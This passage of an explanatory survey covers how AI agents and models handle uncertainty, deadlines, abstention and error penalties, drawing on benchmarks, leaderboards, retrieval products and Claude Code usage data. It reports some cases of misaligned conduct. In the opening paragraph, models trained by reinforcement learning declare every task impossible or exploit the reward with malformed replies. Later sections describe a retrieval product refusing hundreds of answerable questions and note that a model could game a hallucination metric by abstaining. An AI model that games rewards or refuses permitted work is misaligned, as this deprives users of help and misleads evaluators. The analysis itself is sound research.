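Training improved the warnings or made them useless, depending on the method. After training on worked examples, a small model's accuracy at judging whether a puzzle was still solvable rose from 25.5% to about 90%. When Lin and colleagues used reinforcement learning without those examples, the model either declared every task impossible, like the models that learned to abstain on everything, or exploited the reward with malformed replies.

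### Negotiating against a clock

The theory of waiting recommends that an agent lower its required confidence as a deadline approaches, but the agent can do this only if it knows how close the deadline is. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a model negotiate a job contract with a time limit of four, five or six minutes. Each message took as long as a person would need to say it aloud, and the agents had no clock.

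When the prompt gave the time limit only at the start, copies of GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT at the time, reached a deal in 4% of 300 negotiations. When they were also told the seconds remaining at every turn, they reached a deal in 32%. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but the agents accepted them more often when they could see the time remaining. When the limit was set in turns (five to nine) instead of minutes, at least 98% of negotiations ended in a deal, so the model could negotiate under a limit when it could count how much was left.

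Replacing the countdown with the words "Deadline approaching-act with urgency" produced even more deals, although the message contained no number. Here too, a model could have the relevant figure in its prompt and use it poorly, as Moon found with confidence thresholds.

Telling the model to estimate the elapsed time itself had mixed results:

| Model | Limit stated once | Model estimates the time | Seconds remaining on every turn |
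|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may track time better. But the countdown helped all three and is easy to add, so a developer shouldn't rely on an agent to track time without one. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a similar benefit from showing a search agent how many tool calls it has left. Without that number, the agent used up its calls on direct searches and failed to find the answer.

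### Training a model to finish on time

In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to work within limits of seconds or minutes and gave it a tool that reports the elapsed time. A late answer earns nothing. An on-time wrong answer earns a small fixed reward, and an on-time right answer earns more, with a bonus for using more of the available time. The scheme penalises timeouts but not errors, and admitting ignorance earns no more than guessing.

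The experiment tested the model on three sets of questions and limited it to 75% of the time it took without a limit. The table shows the percentages of answers that were right, on time but wrong, and late.

| Test | Before training: right / wrong / late | After training: right / wrong / late |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 26.7 / 3.3 / 70.0 | 33.3 / 20.0 / 46.7 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 20.0 / 16.0 / 64.0 | 36.0 / 16.0 / 48.0 |
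| MATH (easier mathematics) | 42.0 / 6.0 / 52.0 | 52.0 / 4.0 / 44.0 |

On GPQA Diamond and MATH, the trained model is better at any error penalty because it gives more right answers without giving more wrong ones. On AIME, it gives 6.7 more right answers per hundred questions but also 16.7 more wrong ones. If a timeout scores zero, the trained model does better on AIME only when the error penalty L is below 0.4. This threshold is rough because the AIME figures are consistent with a set of only 30 problems.

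Ma and colleagues also found that a faster, weaker model can beat a slower, stronger one. In a text adventure game with a limit of 50 to 120 seconds and no delay from tools, the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than the 14- and 32-billion ones, because it could take more turns. When each action took about 50 seconds, the largest model did best.

### Forcing an answer in the last minutes

In *Rethinking Agentic Search with PI-SERINI*, Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026) gave a search agent 300 seconds per question. After 210 seconds, the software blocked the agent's search tools and instructed it to submit its best answer immediately. If no answer arrived by 300 seconds, the software ended the run. A language model graded the replies and was instructed to mark any reply without a final answer as incorrect.

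This test scores a missing answer the same as a wrong one, so a forced guess can't lower the score, but the instruction removes the option to abstain. The agent states its confidence, so a user could discount a low-confidence answer, although the stated confidence doesn't affect the accuracy score.

The table compares three stopping rules for GPT-5.4 on 100 questions. The numbers of right answers are published, but the numbers of wrong and missing answers are inferred from a second published accuracy figure, on the assumption that it covers only answered questions. That assumption fits the data. Scores are in points per hundred questions, and a missing answer scores zero.

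| Stopping rule | Right / wrong / missing | Score at L = 0 | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 82 / 16 / 2 | 82 | 66 | 34 |
| 100 steps | 76 / 6 / 18 | 76 | 70 | 58 |
| 3,600 seconds | 83 / 17 / 0 | 83 | 66 | 32 |

The 300-second rule produced six more right answers and ten more wrong ones than the 100-step rule, so it scores higher only if L is below 0.6. Some of the difference may come from how long the agent could search under each rule rather than from the instruction to submit. A developer could keep the timer and change the instruction to "submit your best answer if you are at least 75% sure, and otherwise say that you could not find it", though the tests of stated thresholds give reason to check whether the agent complies.

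A team of agents needs more elaborate rules for the end of a run. *ArcticSwarm* (Yoon, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system in which up to 16 agents post findings to a shared board. Its main test limits each question to 20,000 seconds, about five and a half hours. At 90% of the limit, the search tools stop returning results and prompt the agents to post what they have. At the limit, the software tells the coordinating agent to report. If there is no report 200 seconds later, the software compiles one from the board without using the model.

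None of the reported runs reached the limit, so the accuracy of such a compiled report is unknown. The software should label the report as a fallback, because a reader could otherwise mistake a collection of unfinished notes for the system's conclusion.

If the coordinating agent declines to answer, the software also sends the report back for a definite answer, up to three times. Normally at least two reviewing agents must confirm an answer before the system can give it, but this check becomes advisory if outstanding work takes longer than a set limit, 300 seconds by default.

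In earlier runs without compulsory checks, answers with both kinds of confirmation were right 86.4% of the time, compared with 35.3% for those with neither. At L = 1, an answer with a 35.3% chance of being right is worth −0.29 points, and the system should abstain unless L is below about 0.55. An answer with both confirmations is worth giving at any penalty up to about 6. The system could therefore abstain if confirmations are missing when time runs out, instead of dropping the requirement.

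### How benchmarks grade a timeout

Many tests count a timeout as a failure, including those by Ma et al., Lin et al., and Hsu et al. None of these tests penalizes a timeout more than a wrong answer, or rewards an agent for announcing early that it won't finish.

Terminal-Bench, a widely used test of agents that work through a computer's command line, can give full marks to a run that times out. Harbor Hub, a public record of test results, lists a run on the task *terminal-bench/extract-moves-from-video* in which GPT-5.4 hit the time limit after more than 35 minutes but still received the maximum reward of 1.00. On another task, it lists five attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 with an average reward of 0.60 and three timeout errors. The five rewards total 3.00, and the two attempts without an error can account for at most 2.00 of that, so at least one timed-out attempt must have received some reward.

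An agent that runs out of time on a question before submitting an answer leaves nothing to grade, but a program or file it was working on can already be usable. If the grader scores whatever exists at the deadline, the agent should save a working version early and then improve it, just as an early forecast protects a forecaster who later misses a submission window. After that, a timeout loses nothing unless it interrupts a change that breaks the work.

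The length of the limit also affects the ranking. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the organisers asked the developers of an agent called OB-1 to resubmit its scores with the correct time limits. OB-1 then returned to first place, but other agents might not have. A score under a deadline also depends on the speed of the server, so testers should publish the time limit, the server load and the number of timeouts with the score.

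## What released systems do when they are unsure

People seldom tell an AI system how bad a wrong answer would be, so a released system mostly follows whatever tendency to answer or abstain it acquired in training. A tester can still score its answers afterwards using any penalty for wrong ones.

In the SimpleQA results that OpenAI published in 2025, o4-mini was slightly more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini. But if a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns zero, o4-mini scores lower than gpt-5-thinking-mini once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about 0.04 points. Above 0.32, o4-mini scores lower than a system that never answers. Gpt-5-thinking-mini, which got 22% of the questions right and 26% wrong, scores lower than that system once the penalty exceeds about 0.85.

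### Leaderboards that penalise errors

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs a public leaderboard with an error penalty of 1 point. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test behind it, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100, and a model that never answers gets 0.

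In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the leading models scored only slightly above zero on a reliability benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro then took first place with 13 points, and only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

Scores have risen a great deal since. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54 points, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. This version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so easier questions do not explain the rise. Memorisation probably doesn't either, because models score almost the same on the published questions as on those the company keeps private.

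Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Its score of 46 implies that it got about 22% of the questions wrong. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. If neither model changed which questions it answered when the penalty changed, Fable would lead at penalties below about 0.5 and Carbon at higher ones. At a penalty of L = 3, Carbon would score about 45 points and Fable about 2. A system that never answers would beat Fable at penalties above about 3, but would beat Carbon only at penalties above about 13.

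### When a lower hallucination rate is worse

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right. Fable 5.1's figures imply a rate of about 22/32, or 69%. About 24% of its answers are false, leaving aside partial answers, though a reader could easily take the rate to mean that 69% are.

A commenter in a forum thread started by oshrimpton (2026) shows how the hallucination rate can mislead in comparisons between models. Out of 100 questions, model A gets 50 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 30. Model B gets 20 right and 20 wrong and abstains on 60. A's hallucination rate is 20/50, or 40%, and B's is 20/80, or 25%. But A has 30 more right answers and the same number of errors, so it scores 30 points more than B whatever the penalty for errors. Selective risk correctly ranks A ahead, with 29%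 for A and 50% for B.

A model can even lower its hallucination rate by abstaining on questions it would have answered correctly. If A abstained on 20 of the questions it got right, its rate would fall from 40% to 29%.

Another commenter defends the rate for questions about events after a model's training ended. No model can answer those from memory, so it should be judged on whether it abstains. This is fair, but the published rate comes from a different mix of questions. A third commenter suggests that the questions a knowledgeable model misses may also be the ones where a mistake is hardest to notice.

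Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 4%, but is not among the top three by score, so it must have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Argon would need a penalty of at least about 4 to overtake Carbon.

The hallucination rate also affects a more prominent ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. According to Raschka, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and the non-hallucination rate (100% minus the hallucination rate) makes up 5%. The error penalty implied by these weights varies by model. For a model with Carbon's results, replacing an abstention with a wrong answer lowers the index about 1.4 times as much as replacing it with a right answer raises it, so L is about 1.4.

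For a model with Fable 5.1's results, replacing an abstention with a right answer leaves the index almost unchanged. Accuracy rises, but the hallucination rate also rises, because the same number of errors is divided by a smaller number of questions the model didn't answer correctly. This nearly cancels the gain. A developer who tuned such a model on this part of the index would have little reason to make it give more right answers. The leaderboard's main score avoids this problem by subtracting wrong answers from right ones.

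### Questions that the documents could not answer

Many companies use retrieval products, which search a customer's documents and have a language model answer from what they find. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three of these products, from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai, in August 2026. The study gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified three times. Each document was collected to answer one of the questions, but 18 did not contain the answer. A product that keeps to its documents should decline to answer those 18 questions.

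A wrong answer lost 4 points, so a product should have answered only when it was at least 80% sure. The researchers did not tell the products about this penalty, because they wanted to measure how the products behave as sold. They also deducted 4 points for any answer to the 18 unanswerable questions, even if it was factually correct, since the product must have drawn it from the model's memory.

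The table gives average scores per question. The last column, calculated from the published counts, shows the scores at L = 9 if every factually correct answer earns a point.

| Product | Right | Abstained | Unanswerable questions answered | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 9 | L = 9, correct answers always count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 94.8% | 3.3% | 22.2% | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
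| Google | 96.8% | 0.2% | 98.1% | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 | 0.698 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 86.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 | 0.665 |

All three products were right 97% to 98% of the time when they answered, and they differed mainly in how often they declined. Google's product had the highest accuracy but answered in 53 of 54 attempts at the unanswerable questions. OpenAI's product scored highest at every penalty. The difference between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai on the unanswerable questions is about one question in 18, which is too small to be meaningful.

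CustomGPT.ai overtakes Google at L = 9, but only because of the rule that penalizes correct answers from memory. Google's product gave 33 correct answers to the unanswerable questions, and the rule turned each from a gain of 1 point into a loss of 9. If correct answers always counted, CustomGPT.ai would overtake Google only at a penalty of about 13.

Whether the rule is right depends on the customer. An editor who wants the year a bridge opened doesn't mind where a correct answer came from. A law firm that asks what a contract says needs the answer to come from the contract, because a model's memory is no guide to a private document. A product that never declines a question is likely to invent answers about private documents, according to do Rosario and colleagues, though they tested only public facts.

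All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. They disclose this and have released their records so that others can recompute the results. The instructions for the OpenAI and Google products included wording for declining. A limitation of the CustomGPT.ai platform kept that wording from reaching its own product, which still declined most often.

The system abstained unnecessarily on 289 questions whose answers were in the documents. If it would have answered all of them correctly, abstaining on them lowered its score by almost 0.10 points per question, slightly more than its wrong answers did at L = 4.

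### How often agents stop to ask

Usage records show how agents behave with real users, who interrupt when an agent goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on hundreds of thousands of sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. It divides the work into turns, each of which begins when Claude starts working and ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts.

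New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users also let it work without approving each action in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each action to watching and interrupting.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments. The increase is hard to judge without knowing how much was unclear in each kind of task. If complex tasks contain five times as many unclear points as simple ones, an agent that asks twice as often asks about a smaller share of them.

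Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for 500,000 stops and 500,000 interruptions. The table shows the most common.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
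| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

When people interrupted Claude to supply context or corrections, Claude probably should have asked first in some cases. If new and experienced users interrupt for the same reasons in the same proportions, people did this in roughly 2% to 3% of turns. That figure is a poor estimate of how often Claude should have asked, since some corrections concern plain mistakes and users don't notice every wrong guess. In about another 1% of turns, people interrupted because Claude was slow or doing too much, which is a kind of timeout set by the user on the spot.

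It matters more that agents ask when unsure where people are less involved. Among actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The right penalty for a mistake is therefore probably modest for most actions, provided that somebody notices the mistake. If a developer set a single default for when to ask based on that 0.8%, agents would ask too often about the rest.

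### Why a silence is hard to interpret

A system can decline to answer without being unsure. CustomGPT.ai's product declined an answerable question 289 times, and in 258 of those cases its search had returned no sources. It may decline whenever the search finds nothing, without estimating its chance of being right. Google's search returned something on practically every question, so the same rule would almost never make Google's product abstain. When Claude Code stops to request a password, it is also blocked rather than uncertain.

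You also can't tell from the number of abstentions how many right answers a system withheld. Suppose someone made gpt-5-thinking-mini answer the 52 questions in every hundred on which it abstained. If it got 10% of them right, abstaining had withheld about 5 right answers and prevented 47 errors, which is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is above about 0.11. If it got 40% right, abstaining had withheld 21 right answers and prevented 31 errors, and the penalty would have to exceed about 0.67. OpenAI's published percentages are consistent with both cases. A tester can find out how many right answers were withheld by asking for a guess after every abstention, as Zong and colleagues did with GPT-5 mini.

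How much a user loses when a system asks a question or declines to answer is harder to measure, because it depends on what the user does next. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds. If Claude then asks a question while the user is at lunch and waits an hour for a reply, the wait is 80 times as long as the work before it. If the user is watching the screen, the same question may take only a few seconds. A count of questions treats these cases the same, so an evaluator would also need to record how long the user took to reply and whether the reply changed the result. When the system declines to answer, the evaluator would need to record whether the user found the answer elsewhere or went without it.

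### What developers say they want

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The December 2025 version ranked a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but assigned no numerical values to these outcomes. Scoring by accuracy contradicts that ranking because a wrong answer scores the same as no answer.

The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) also included examples of how to reply when the facts are incomplete. If a user reports getting dizzy on standing up, the model should name the usual cause, mention others and suggest seeing a doctor if the symptoms persist. Stating the diagnosis as a fact breaks the guidelines. So does responding to a user who asks whether to buy a certain stock with only a disclaimer of expertise and a list of things to consider. OpenAI therefore wanted its models to avoid both bluffing and unhelpful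 caution, often by giving a qualified answer, which a test that scores replies only as right, wrong or blank cannot credit. The same version advised agents to ask for the user's authorisation, or avoid the interaction, when it is unclear whether a tool is trustworthy.

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec around five values in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address, which would include most questions where the user hasn't mentioned the stakes. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty now includes the model being truthful about what it is uncertain of.

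Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the old and new texts similar in philosophy and in practice. Under the new text, models should seek clarification as needed and check with the user if they expect that the user might not endorse the request on reflection. OpenAI has therefore probably kept its preference for no answer over a wrong answer, whether or not the new text still includes the explicit ranking.

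OpenAI's Model Spec describes a goal, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its deployed models do not yet fully reflect it. Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, but doesn't say how much of a user's time a question may take.

Any error penalty above zero ranks a correct answer first, abstaining second and a wrong answer last, so the ranking alone doesn't determine how sure a model should be before it answers. With a penalty of 0.02, it should answer whenever it is more than 2% sure, but with a penalty of 50, it should wait until it is 98% sure. The size of the penalty also determines which of two OpenAI models from 2025 scores higher, since o4-mini leads at 0.02 and gpt-5-thinking-mini leads at 0.05.
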